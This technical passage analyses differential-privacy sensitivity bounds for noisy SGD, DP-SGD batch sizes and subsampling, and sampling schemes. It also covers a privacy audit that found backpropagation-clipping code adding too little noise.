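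Δ = 2ηL / (b(1 − ρ^(n/b))).

Wu and colleagues give the same formula for single records, with n in the exponent. Their rule for batches would divide it by b but leave the exponent at n. Dividing by b is right because a batch makes each contribution b times smaller, but the exponent should also change because each pass has b times fewer steps to shrink earlier contributions. In the convex case without a penalty, the bound 2kLη/b does not rely on shrinking, so dividing by b alone is correct.

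For the running example with L = 1 and η = 0.5, ρ is 0.995:

| Batch size | Steps per pass | Chen and colleagues' bound | Single-record bound divided by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.00010 |

Raising the batch size from 1 to 50 cuts the bound by a factor of 32, and all further increases combined cut it by only another factor of 1.6. The bound cannot fall below 2L/(λn), here 0.02, because 1 − ρ^(n/b) is at most ηλn/b. Larger batches stop helping much at a batch size of around ηλn, which is 50 in this example. Below that size, the gap from one use of the record shrinks almost to zero before the next use, and the bound is close to 2ηL/b. Far above it, contributions from many passes add up.

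As in the convex case, a smaller step size has the same effect on the bound as a larger batch. The quantity ρ^(n/b) is close to exp(−λn · η/b), so the bound depends almost entirely on the ratio η/b. Batches of one record with η = 0.01 give a bound of 0.032, the same as batches of 50 with η = 0.5.

These figures hold for any number of passes, and a short run can have a lower sensitivity. Ten full-batch steps have a sensitivity of at most 0.00098. But each step is only guaranteed to close 0.5% of the distance to the minimum, so ten steps may barely change the model.

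A simple loss shows that the formula is exact. Let each record be a vector z of length at most 1, with loss (λ/2)‖w‖² − ⟨z, w⟩. The gradient is λw − z, so the update is wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ + ηz̄ₜ, where z̄ₜ is the mean of the batch. If the replaced record changes from z to −z, with ‖z‖ = 1, and is in the last batch, its contributions add up to the series above. With full batches, the gap is 0.0001 after one step and larger after two, so the last entry in the right-hand column does not hold at the second step.

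### How much of the worst case comes from the record's position

The high values for small batches come from records near the end of a pass. After many passes, the bound for a record in batch j is the worst-case bound times ρ^(n/b − j). Averaging this over all n/b positions gives

(1/(n/b)) · 2ηL/(b(1 − ρ)) = 2L/(λn),

since 1 − ρ = ηλ here. The average over positions is thus 0.02 for every batch size. A larger batch brings the worst position closer to the average, and that is all it does.

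Chen and colleagues use this in two ways. If the trainer shuffles the data once and keeps the order secret, the replaced record is equally likely to be in any batch, so they average over its possible positions inside the formula for Rényi privacy loss. This reduces the loss only modestly, because the formula averages exponentials and the positions with the greatest loss dominate the average. With batches of 50, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each coordinate and δ = 0.00001, the secret order lowers ε from about 0.77 to 0.67. Unlike Wu and colleagues' analysis, this one no longer holds if the order becomes public.

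Averaging the weights lowers the bound much more. Chen and colleagues periodically replace the current weights with their average over the last few passes, which also reduces the oscillation of SGD near the minimum. The gap between two averages is at most the average of the gaps. Over one full pass, a gap that starts at the worst-case value and shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step has an average of 2L/(λn), by the same sum as before, wherever in the pass the record comes up. With batches of one record and η = 0.5, releasing the average over the last pass instead of the final weights lowers the bound from 1.0 to 0.02. This matches the lowest bound a larger batch could achieve, and training still takes 10,000 small steps per pass.

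In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the full method matched or beat the competing private algorithms on five datasets, with λ = 0.001 and batches of 4,000. Four of the datasets have between 38,000 and 49,000 records, so ηλn is at most a few hundred for any step size the analysis allows. For these datasets, batches of 4,000 were therefore far larger than the size at which increasing the batch stops lowering the sensitivity.

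### With a decreasing step size, the batch size cancels

Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses the step size min(1/β, 1/(λt)) at step t. Consider a use of the replaced record at a step where the size is 1/(λt). It adds at most 2L/(bλt) to the gap. Every later step s shrinks the gap by 1 − 1/s, and these factors telescope:

(t/(t + 1)) · ((t + 1)/(t + 2)) · … · ((T − 1)/T) = t/T.

The contribution at the end of training is therefore 2L/(bλT), regardless of t. An early use has a larger effect but also more time to fade. The record comes up k times in T = kn/b steps, so the total is

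k · 2L/(bλT) = k · 2L/(bλ · kn/b) = 2L/(λn).

The batch size cancels exactly. Contributions from the first steps, where the size is 1/β, obey the same limit.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless claim "a factor b improvement for all our sensitivity bounds", and they divided by b when setting the noise in their experiments. With L = 2 and b = 50, their formula gives 4/(λnb), or 0.0008 in the running example.

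The loss (λ/2)‖w‖² − ⟨z, w⟩ shows that this is too small. With step size 1/(λt), the update becomes

t·wₜ = (t − 1)·wₜ₋₁ + z̄ₜ/λ,

so after whole passes the final weights are the mean of the data divided by λ, for any batch size. Replacing z by −z moves them by 2/(λn) = 0.02, which is 25 times the sensitivity that the formula gives. The weights also stay within the ball of radius 1/λ throughout, so projection cannot repair the bound.

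The sensitivity of regularised logistic regression can also exceed the formula's value. Suppose one record has a single non-zero feature that is zero in every other record, and the neighbouring dataset flips this record's label. The weight on that feature stays close to zero, so the model gives each label a probability of about one half. Each use of the record therefore pushes the weight about half as hard as the worst case allows, upward in one run and downward in the other. If the record is in the last batch of each pass, the final weights differ by about 1/(λn) = 0.01, or 12 times the formula's value. A trainer who uses the formula to set the noise for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 would get an actual ε of about 1.25 for this person's label.

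The division still fails if t counts records instead of updates, which makes the steps shorter. In the same example, ten passes with batches of 50 then leave a gap of more than 0.017 if the record is in the first batch.

No published correction to the paper seems to exist, so the cancellation described here rests on a derivation from Wu and colleagues' own lemma. Watson and colleagues repeat the claim, listing batch size among the settings that make SGD more stable, with an effect proportional to 1/b, and citing Wu and colleagues for the matching privacy result. This is right for a convex loss with a fixed step size and number of passes, but Watson and colleagues' general theorem on stability and sensitivity assumes strong convexity, where the 1/b rule breaks down.

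The error affects the published accuracy figures only for models with a weight penalty. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues trained with λ = 0.0001, n = 60,000 and b = 50, so their formula gives a sensitivity of 0.013, while the corrected bound is 0.33. With a total ε of 4 split over ten models of 50 weights each, the average length of the noise vector added to each model would rise from 1.7 to 42.

Their test of batch sizes from 50 to 200, in which accuracy approached that of training without noise, also used the penalty. The noise shrank by a factor of four while the true sensitivity bound did not change, so the test is no evidence that larger batches help at a fixed level of privacy. Their finding that extra passes require no additional noise still holds, because 2L/(λn) does not depend on the number of passes k.

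### When 2/(λn) is loose

Lowy and Razaviyayn show that the general bound 2L/(λn) is at most a factor of two too large, by constructing a loss whose sensitivity is L/(λn). Their example has curvature λ/2 rather than the λ they state, but the loss (λ/2)‖w‖² − ⟨z, w⟩, with ‖z‖ ≤ 1, has curvature λ and gives the same result. In a ball of radius 1/λ, it has L = 2 and a sensitivity of 2/(λn), which is L/(λn). The general bound is twice this because L includes the gradient of the penalty, which cancels when the losses for two data points are subtracted.

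The logistic loss gets fairly close to the bound. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 records share the same label and the same feature vector of length 1. The model's weight along that vector settles at about 3.4. Suppose also that the last record and its replacement both contradict the majority, but from opposite sides, each at an angle of about 62 degrees to the direction that would contradict it most. The model misclassifies both, and the exact minimizers for the two datasets are about 1.46/(λn) apart. The bound for regularized logistic regression therefore can't be lowered by more than about 27% without further assumptions about the data.

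For other losses, the bound can be far larger than the true sensitivity. Lowy and Razaviyayn give the example of a squared error (β/2)‖Mw − z‖², where M is a symmetric matrix that makes the curvature λ in some directions and up to β in others. The minimizer is M⁻¹ times the data mean, so they can calculate its sensitivity directly. The general bound is at least 2√(β/λ) times as large, which is a factor of 20 when β = 1 and λ = 0.01. It combines the largest gradient a record can have with the smallest curvature of the loss, but in this example a record's gradient is small in the directions of low curvature, because M also scales the gradient.

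Sensitivity bounds are looser when they start from a weaker property, such as uniform stability, the most that replacing one record can change the loss on any record. For a λ-strongly convex loss with uniform stability s, Watson and colleagues prove a sensitivity of at most √(2s/λ). Regularized training in the running example has s = 0.02, so this bound is 2.0, a hundred times the direct bound of 0.02. But their theorem also applies to algorithms for which only a stability result exists, such as some accelerated forms of gradient descent.

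It is also possible to leave the path of SGD out of the analysis. Lowy and Razaviyayn let the trainer use any optimizer that brings the average loss to within α of its minimum. The result is then at most √(2α/λ) from the minimizer, so the sensitivity is at most

2L/(λn) + 2√(2α/λ).

For L = 1, the extra term is no larger than the main one if α ≤ 1/(2λn²), which is 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the running example. The batch size then affects only how fast the optimizer reaches that α.

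### What the penalty costs

Neither the ball nor the batch size can reduce the sensitivity of a fully trained model below 2/(λn), so the trainer can lower this limit only by increasing n or λ. A larger λ means less noise, but it also pulls the weights towards zero. Lowy and Razaviyayn extend output perturbation to losses that are convex but not strongly convex by adding a penalty and choosing its strength to balance these two effects.

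For logistic regression with δ = 0, the noise has average length 2d/(λnε) and raises the unpenalized loss by at most that amount. If the best unpenalized model has length at most R, the penalty costs at most λR²/2. With d = 50, ε = 1 and R = 10, the sum of the two is smallest at these values:

| Records | Best λ | Bound on the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 1.41 |
| 500,000 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

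A model with all weights at zero has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the guarantee is useful for 500,000 records but not for 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and real models usually do better. Watson and colleagues conclude that private models may need a stronger penalty than the same models trained without noise, and their experiments support this.

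## Neural networks trained with clipped gradients and large batches

DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues brought to deep learning in 2016, combines clipping with noisy SGD, so it needs neither the known gradient bound L nor the convex loss on which the results for logistic regression depend. (Some researchers instead limit the weights of each layer, which bounds the gradients without clipping.)

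At each step, every record joins the batch with probability b/n, independently of the others. This is *Poisson sampling*, and b is now the expected batch size. The trainer clips the gradient gᵢ of each record in the batch, adds up the results, adds Gaussian noise and divides by b:

g̃ = (1/b) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise), where clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

The noise has standard deviation σC in each coordinate. From here on, σ is the *noise multiplier*, the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to C.

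Clipping applies the projection Π from before, with radius C, to a gradient instead of the weights. The trainer chooses the bound C, unlike L, and a low C distorts the gradient. Suppose three records have one-dimensional gradients of 4, −1 and −1. Their average is 0.67, but with C = 1 the clipped average is −0.33, so the step goes in the wrong direction.

### Why dividing by b does not make a step more private

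When each gradient is clipped to norm C, adding or removing a record changes the average over a batch of size b by at most C/b, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C/b. Both bounds shrink as b grows.

The trainer divides both the clipped gradient sum and its noise by the batch size b, so the noise in the average shrinks as fast as the sensitivity. With C = 1 and σ = 1, a batch of 100 gives a sensitivity of 0.01 and noise of 0.01, and a batch of 1,000 gives 0.001 for both. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) treats the division as a rescaling that the trainer could equally fold into the step size. A step's privacy loss depends on σ and the sampling rate b/n, and code that divides the noise by b twice breaks the guarantee.

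In the earlier example of noisy SGD, doubling the batch from 100 to 200 while keeping the noise in the averaged gradient at 0.1 raised the noise multiplier σ from 10 to 20. This extra noise on the summed gradient halved ε.

### The noise that a larger batch needs

Training on all n records for T steps with noise multiplier σ is exactly as private as one noisy release with multiplier σ/√T. If a single release needs multiplier s for the chosen ε and δ, full-batch training needs σ = s√T. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ under add-or-remove adjacency, s is about 4.2.

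If the trainer uses smaller batches in a fixed, public order, so that each record is in k of the T steps, the multiplier is s√k for any batch size b. The averaged gradient then has noise s√k · C/b, so doubling the batch size halves the noise.

If the batches are secret random samples, a larger batch also weakens the amplification by subsampling. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, prove that the gain and the loss cancel in the limit of many steps. Let σ(q, T) be the smallest multiplier that gives a fixed ε and δ over T steps at sampling rate q = b/n. Then

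σ(q, T) / (q · σ(1, T)) → 1 as T → ∞.

The multiplier is therefore close to (b/n) · s√T, and the noise in the averaged gradient is close to

σC/b ≈ s√T · C/n,

which does not contain b.

Räisä and colleagues consider a single record with value 1. At each step, the record contributes 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². To keep ε and δ fixed as the number of steps T grows, σ² has to grow at least in proportion to T. The variance from sampling is only q(1 − q), so it becomes negligible compared with σ², and each step becomes nearly indistinguishable from one in which the record always contributes q. Dividing by q turns this into a full-batch step with noise multiplier σ/q. They show that the total difference between the two versions over all T steps also vanishes as T grows.

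The limit also connects DP-SGD with output perturbation. If the noise from all T steps simply accumulates in the weights, its standard deviation in each weight is ηCT · s/n. Without noise, the weights could travel a path of length at most ηCT, so the ratio of noise to maximum path length is s/n, or 2s/n under replace-one. Output perturbation for convex losses with a constant step size gives the same 2s/n, because its sensitivity bound was 2/n of the maximum path length. With public batches in a fixed order, the ratio under add-or-remove is s/√(nb), which is 32 times higher than s/n for a million records and batches of 1,000. Secret sampling lets a small batch reach the ratio that otherwise requires a full batch.

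### How close real runs come to the limit

*Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) gives multipliers for two runs on a million records, both with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ under Poisson sampling. The table compares the noise in the averaged gradient with the noise full batches would need for the same number of steps, s√T · C/n.

| Expected batch | Steps | Passes | σ | Noise in the average | Noise with full batches |
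|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.00075 C | 0.00030 C |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 2.26 | 0.00023 C | 0.00021 C |

With batches of 10,000, the noise is only 7% above the full-batch level. Removing that 7% by using the full batch would take 2,500 passes over the data instead of 25. With batches of 1,000, the noise is 2.5 times the full-batch level, so a larger batch would help much more.

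The effect of batch size on privacy depends on σ. Over many sampled steps, the privacy loss is roughly that of a single Gaussian release whose squared signal-to-noise ratio is T(b/n)²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so reducing b and σ by the same factor leaves the ratio nearly unchanged. At σ = 2.26, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is 0.22 and 1/σ² is 0.20. At σ = 0.75, they are 4.9 and 1.8, and the Gaussian approximation also becomes rough. Once σ falls below about 1, a smaller batch no longer allows a proportional cut in the noise.

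Räisä and colleagues found the same pattern with a privacy accountant, a program that computes ε numerically. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise in the averaged gradient exceeded the full-batch level in every setting they tried, and by the most at the lowest sampling rates. The noise approached the full-batch level after fewer steps when ε was small, because a small ε requires a large σ.

For a single step, they conjectured that the noise always falls as the batch grows, provided that ε and q are at least 4δ, and Nikita Kalinin later proved the condition behind this. The claim can fail when q is close to δ, because the slack δ in the definition already covers the exposure of a record that enters the batch with probability at most δ, so that record needs no noise.

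A larger batch also reduces SGD's sampling error, which comes from computing each gradient on only some of the records. For a network with a million weights, though, this reduction is smaller than the reduction in privacy noise. With batches of 1,000, the sampling error of the averaged gradient has a typical length of at most 0.03C, compared with 0.75C for the privacy noise. With batches of 10,000, the sampling error is at most 0.01C and the privacy noise is 0.23C.

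Räisä and colleagues conclude that amplification by subsampling saves computation but does not give better models than training without it. Their proof concerns gradient variance at a fixed number of steps, and lower variance does not always mean higher accuracy.

### Large batches can hurt accuracy at equal noise

*Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) compares batch sizes for image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet for 72,000 steps. The step size and σ/b were constant, so the averaged gradient had the same amount of added noise at every batch size. Smaller batches gave clearly better accuracy. An earlier study of DP-SGD had found the same effect, and Sander and colleagues repeated the experiment without clipping to see whether clipping caused it. Small batches still did better, even though at a batch size of 128 the added noise had a larger norm than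 the gradient.

Sander and colleagues attribute the effect to the *implicit bias* of SGD, its tendency to find certain solutions among those that fit the training data equally well. Unlike Gaussian noise, the randomness of batch sampling moves the weights only in directions that the records' gradients span, and it vanishes near a perfect fit when the model can fit all the data. They analyse a toy network in which this randomness leads SGD to sparser solutions than full-batch descent, and prove that SGD with added noise keeps this preference if the noise shrinks with the loss. The noise in DP-SGD doesn't shrink this way, so the theory only partly explains the ImageNet result.

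This doesn't mean that private training should use small batches, because the same σ/b can give very different levels of privacy. To match the noise in the table's second row with batches of 1,000, σ would have to be 0.226. A single gradient at the clipping threshold would then shift the noisy sum by 4.4 standard deviations. An attacker who knew the rest of the batch could tell whether the record was in it with an error rate of about 1.4%. Sander and colleagues accept that strong privacy requires large batches, and suggest borrowing methods that make large batches work in ordinary training.

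### Batches of fixed and random size

All the multipliers above assume Poisson sampling, but most software shuffles the data and cuts it into batches of equal size. Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for hardware designed for fixed shapes, and picking records at random is slow when the dataset does not fit in memory. People who train on shuffled batches often report the ε for Poisson sampling anyway.

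Chua and colleagues show how wrong this can be by comparing three ways of splitting one pass into 10,000 batches, at δ = 10⁻⁶. They keep the datasets the same size by using *zero-out* neighbours, where a blank record with a zero gradient replaces a real one. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the resulting ε means essentially the same as it does under add-or-remove.

| σ | Poisson sampling | Shuffled batches | Fixed order |
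|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 | about 10.997 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 | – |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling gives almost no more protection than a fixed public order. One reason is that all the batches have the same size, so the sums of the batches without a given record help an attacker work out which batch contains it. Under Poisson sampling, each record joins each batch independently, so the other batches give no information about it. Shuffling is never worse than a fixed order, but Poisson sampling can be, because a record may by chance enter several batches, which gives a higher δ than the fixed order when ε is large enough.

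*Random allocation* is a newer compromise that assigns each record to a random step (or a random set of k steps) independently of the other records. Each record takes part a fixed number of times, as with shuffling, but the batch sizes still vary. For the two runs in the earlier table, with one random step per record in each pass, Feldman and colleagues get multipliers of 0.74 and 2.23, slightly lower than for Poisson sampling.

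### Truncated batches

A trainer can use Poisson sampling on hardware that needs fixed input shapes by capping the batch size. The program pads smaller batches with blank examples and cuts larger ones down to a random subset of the maximum size.

Cutting an oversized sample down to a cap can change the sensitivity. Suppose the cap is 1,000 and the sample contains 1,001 records, including yours. If your record is one of the 1,000 kept, removing it from the dataset lets the leftover record take its place. The sum then loses one gradient and gains another, so it can shift by 2C instead of C. Under replace-one, the sample keeps its size and the sum could already shift by 2C, so the cut doesn't increase the sensitivity. Under add-or-remove, the larger shift is a problem at low noise. In a step where the sample exceeds the cap, the run with σ = 0.75 behaves as if σ were 0.375.

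Ganesh analysed this case in 2025 and showed that the doubled sensitivity matters only to the extent that batches can overflow. The trainer can make overflow unlikely by keeping the expected batch size well below the cap, but then many slots in each batch are blank.

Feldman and colleagues propose adding a random number of dummy records with zero gradients to each batch before cutting it to size. The number comes from a fixed public distribution, and the analysis assumes the attacker can see the total count of real and dummy records. Given that count, a batch without your record has one more dummy in its place. The program keeps the same random positions in both cases, so the two batches differ in one entry, which is your gradient in one batch and zero in the other, and the sum changes by at most C.

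Publishing the count weakens privacy slightly, because removing a record lowers the count by one in the few steps that sample that record. In both runs, ε rose by less than 1% when the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is about 32 for batches of 1,000 and about 100 for batches of 10,000. The dummies also help when a server can count incoming messages, as in training across many phones. The usual Poisson analysis fails there because it assumes that batch sizes stay secret.

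With a cap of 1,000, ε for plain truncation rose to about 15.5 as real records filled more of each batch. With dummy records, ε stayed close to its value without truncation over most of the range. Truncation therefore need not add much privacy loss, but a trainer who truncates and reports the ordinary Poisson figure understates the loss.

### A claimed limit on DP-SGD

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy with high accuracy against a worst-case attacker. Their theorem is narrower. It covers one pass of shuffled training with M batches, and it proves that at least one of these holds:

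σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

Here κ measures how much better than guessing an attacker can do. An attacker who guesses has false positive and false negative rates that add up to 1, and the best attack lowers this sum by at least κ√2.

The proof uses a simple attack. For each batch, the attacker subtracts the known gradients and measures what remains along the direction of the target's gradient, in units of the noise. Without the target, the resulting M numbers are all pure noise, and the largest is typically at most about √(2 ln M). The target adds 1/σ to the number for its batch. If 1/σ is greater than √(2 ln M), that number tends to stand out, so the attacker only has to look at the maximum. A similar result holds for Poisson sampling, with the κ bound multiplied by about 0.63, because the target misses the whole pass with probability about 1/e.

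The threshold on σ is low, at 0.29 for 390 batches and 0.27 for 1,000 batches. The run that Feldman and colleagues calibrated to ε = 1 over five passes has 1,000 batches per pass and σ = 0.75, so the theorem does not rule it out. Below the threshold, with 390 batches and 50,000 records, the theorem proves only that ε is at least 0.95, a value that would count as strong privacy in deep learning. A numerical accountant gives an ε of at least 19.5 after a single pass with σ right at the threshold.

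The theorem says nothing about accuracy. That part of the argument rests on experiments, such as these runs of 25 passes on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, with shuffled batches and σ at the threshold:

| Batch size | Steps | σ | Noise in the average | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 9,750 | 0.29 | 0.0023 C | 82.2% | 43.4% |
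| 512 | 2,425 | 0.33 | 0.0006 C | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 300 | 0.45 | 0.0001 C | 54.5% | 48.3% |

Private training lowers accuracy by 39 percentage points at the smallest batch size and by 6 at the largest. The largest batches do badly mainly because the model trains for only 300 steps, which hurts the ordinary model too. Ertan and van Dijk also chose the step sizes for training without noise, and say they were not aiming for peak accuracy.

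The runs show that DP-SGD needs a lot of noise on a small dataset, since even the amount used here is far too little for a meaningful guarantee. But they don't establish a general barrier. With a million records and 100 batches per pass, the threshold is 0.33 and the corresponding noise in the average is 0.00003C, about a seventieth of the noise in the table's first row. Batches can grow with the dataset at the same M, and the theorem doesn't limit how large they get.

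### How much a typical record matters

The worst-case analysis treats every record as if its gradient had length C at every step. Adding a record to a batch shifts the sum by that record's clipped gradient, whatever else is in the batch. This shift can be tiny for a record the model already fits well. Without subsampling, the Rényi privacy loss of a step is proportional to the square of the shift's length, so a gradient of length 0.1C causes a hundredth of the worst-case loss.

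These smaller losses are harder to add up over a run because the length of a record's gradient depends on the current weights, which are themselves random. Ordinary accounting assumes the worst weights at every step, and for those the gradient may always have length C. *Gradients Look Alike* replaces this worst case with a kind of average over the weights that training reaches. But its theorem measures the loss at a higher Rényi order, up to twice the original, which makes the first few steps count for more than in the ordinary analysis.

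The experiments trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, usually with batches of 128, C = 1 and ε = 10. For some records the bound on privacy loss was more than ten times lower than the worst-case figure, and most of the improvement came in the second half of training. Records that the model classified correctly had lower privacy losses on average than misclassified ones. For the tenth of MNIST records with the lowest privacy loss, the loss was a smaller fraction of the worst-case figure in runs calibrated to ε = 10 than in runs calibrated to ε = 1. Adding noise therefore does not always help such records as much as the standard accounting suggests, probably because a model that learns better has smaller gradients on them.

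These figures explain why attacks on ordinary records often fail, but a trainer can't use them to reduce the noise, for the same reasons that apply to the gaps measured for logistic regression. Even dropping the most exposed records would leak information through the choice of which to drop.

The result also depends on dividing by the fixed number b. Ordinary SGD divides by the actual number of records in the batch. If a batch has m other records with average gradient ḡ, adding a record with gradient g moves the mean by

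(g − ḡ)/(m + 1).

DP-SGD divides the sum of clipped gradients by the expected batch size b, because dividing by the actual batch size would raise the worst-case sensitivity of the mean from C/b to C, where C is the clipping norm. For example, if a batch contains one example whose gradient has length C, adding a second example with the opposite gradient changes the mean by C. The trainer would therefore need b times as much noise.

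The mean is less sensitive to a typical record than in the worst case, since g is often similar to ḡ and m is rarely small. *Gradients Look Alike* finds that, under the mean rule, the bound for a typical CIFAR-10 record falls as batches get larger, because the means of large batches are all close to the mean of the whole dataset. This trend is the reverse of ordinary amplification by subsampling. In the middle and late stages of training, the bound was more than ten times lower than the worst-case bound for the mean rule. But that worst-case bound is so much higher than the one for the fixed divisor that the improvement is no reason to switch to the mean rule.

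## A privacy audit that found the batch size counted twice

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and then divides by the batch size b. In 2022, a program for private training divided by b first and clipped afterwards, but its developers still divided the sensitivity by b. With batches of 4,096 records, the program added noise 4,096 times too small. The published algorithm does not contain the mistake, so checking the proof would not have revealed it. Researchers at Google found it by attacking the trained models.

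### Clipping inside the network

Ordinary DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every record in the batch, which takes a lot of memory and time. *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that avoids this. During training, the forward pass computes each layer's output from its input. The backward pass starts at the loss and gives each layer an error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output.

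In a fully connected layer, where every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, a record's gradient is the product of its input vector and its error signal. Its length is the product of their lengths, so an input of length 3 and an error signal of length 0.5 give a gradient of length 1.5. If the program shortens every input to length at most C₁ and every error signal to length at most C₂, no record's gradient for that layer can be longer than C₁C₂. Stevens and colleagues derive a similar bound for the convolutional layers used on images, provided the layers have no padding or constant terms.

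Standard software already computes the inputs and error signals of each record, so a few extra lines of code can clip them on the way through. The program then computes the gradient of the whole batch as usual and adds Gaussian noise to each layer. Stevens and colleagues reported large improvements with this method:

| Dataset | Best earlier DP-SGD | Backpropagation clipping | Same method without noise |
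|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% at ε = 2.93 | 98.7% at ε = 0.07 | 98.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% at ε = 2.7 | 88.6% at ε = 0.87 | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.2% at ε = 7.53 | 74.0% at ε = 3.64 | 74.4% |

The noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is surprisingly little for such small values of ε. Stevens and colleagues attributed this to aggressive clipping. Their best settings for MNIST were C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.01, which limit the norm of each layer's gradient to 0.01, about a hundredth of the usual clipping norm. But a lower limit can't explain the result by itself, because once it shortens most of the gradients, it shrinks the useful signal as much as the noise.

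### How the audit worked

An (ε, δ) guarantee limits every attack that tries to tell whether a model's training data included a particular record. Suppose an attack correctly flags a fraction TPR of the models trained with the record, and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those trained without it. Then

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

An auditor can run an attack, measure its true and false positive rates, and calculate the smallest ε consistent with them. If this is larger than the claimed ε, the claim is false. Researchers had mostly used such audits to test how tight a privacy proof was. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used one to look for programming errors.

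The audit used the published code with its best MNIST settings, for which the claimed guarantee was ε = 0.21 at δ = 0.00001. Half of the models were trained on the 60,000 MNIST images and the other half on the same images plus one more. The extra record was a test image with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The attack used only the finished model. If the model's loss on the extra record was below 2.64, the attacker guessed that the record had been in the training data.

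Tramèr and colleagues chose the image by trying the attack on 25 candidates, with 1,000 models for each, and chose the threshold of 2.64 with another 2,000 models. They then discarded all these models and trained new ones, because testing an attack on the models used to tune it makes it look stronger than it is.

For the final test they trained 100,000 models with the extra record and 100,000 without it. The attack flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. With ε = 0.21, e^ε is about 1.23, so 174 false alarms would be compatible with only about 216 correct detections. Allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues put the true positive rate above 4.49% and the false positive rate below 0.274%, which gives

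ε > ln((0.0449 − 0.00001)/0.00274) ≈ 2.79.

The probability that sampling error produced this result is below 10⁻¹⁰. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a much smaller audit of 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The figure of 2.79 is only a lower bound, because a different record might have been easier to detect.

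### Where the factor of b went missing

Stevens and colleagues' code averaged the standard classification loss over the batch, so each record's error signal was already divided by b when the backward pass reached the clipping step. The code then shortened any signal still longer than C₂, so a single record could add up to C₁C₂ to the batch gradient. But the code set the noise for a sensitivity of C₁C₂/b, which is correct under add-or-remove only when the clipping comes before the division.

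Here is an example with four records, b = 4, a limit of C₁C₂ = 1 and one-dimensional gradients:

| Record | Gradient | Clipped, then divided by 4 | Divided by 4, then clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sum | | 0.5 | 2.25 |

Removing record 1 changes the sum by 0.25 if the program clips before dividing, but by 1 if it divides before clipping. In the second case, noise scaled to a sensitivity of 0.25 is four times too small.

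The same calculation works for the audited MNIST run. The network has four layers with weights and each record is in one batch per pass, so 25 passes produce 100 noisy gradients that depend on the record. To reach ε = 0.21, each gradient needs noise with a standard deviation of about 224 times the sensitivity. The true sensitivity bound is 0.01, so the standard deviation should have been 2.24 in each coordinate. The code used a bound of 0.01/4,096 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00055.

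The early division also made the clipping almost useless. A limit of 0.01 after dividing by 4,096 is equivalent to a limit of about 41 before it, while clipping norms for MNIST are usually between 1 and 5. In the last layer, the error signal is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, and its length is never more than √2, so the limit could never take effect there. The low noise that Stevens and colleagues credited to aggressive clipping came from counting the batch size twice.

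If a record reaches the limit, the correct privacy bound for this code is an ε of about 17,700, which is no protection. The audit's figure of 2.79 is much lower, partly because a mislabelled digit stays far below the limit in the last layer. The digit can change that layer's gradient by at most √2/4,096, or 0.00035, so even the noise of 0.00055 hides part of its effect.

Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. Tramèr and colleagues found that the correct noise made the models much less accurate. The last layer has 320 weights, so with C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.01 its noise vector would have a length of about 40, while its gradient can't be longer than √2. Lowering C₂ shrinks the noise, whose length is about 4,000·C₂, but clipping also limits the batch gradient to 4,096·C₂. Once that limit falls below √2, the noise is about as long as the longest possible gradient,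 and lowering C₂ further shrinks both in proportion.

### A check on the length of the batch gradient

Tramèr and colleagues suggest a simple test that would have caught the error. If each of the b records adds at most s to the batch gradient g, the triangle inequality gives

‖g‖ ≤ b·s.

In the example with four records, the claimed sensitivity of 0.25 implies that the sum is at most 1, but the sum is 2.25. The correct sensitivity of 1 implies a limit of 4, and the sum is below it. For the MNIST run, the claimed sensitivity implies that no layer's batch gradient is longer than 0.01, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the code violated this limit.

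Passing the test does not prove that the sensitivity is right. In the example, the faulty code would pass if all four gradients were 1, because the sum would be exactly 1. The test works best early in training, when most records have large gradients that point in similar directions.

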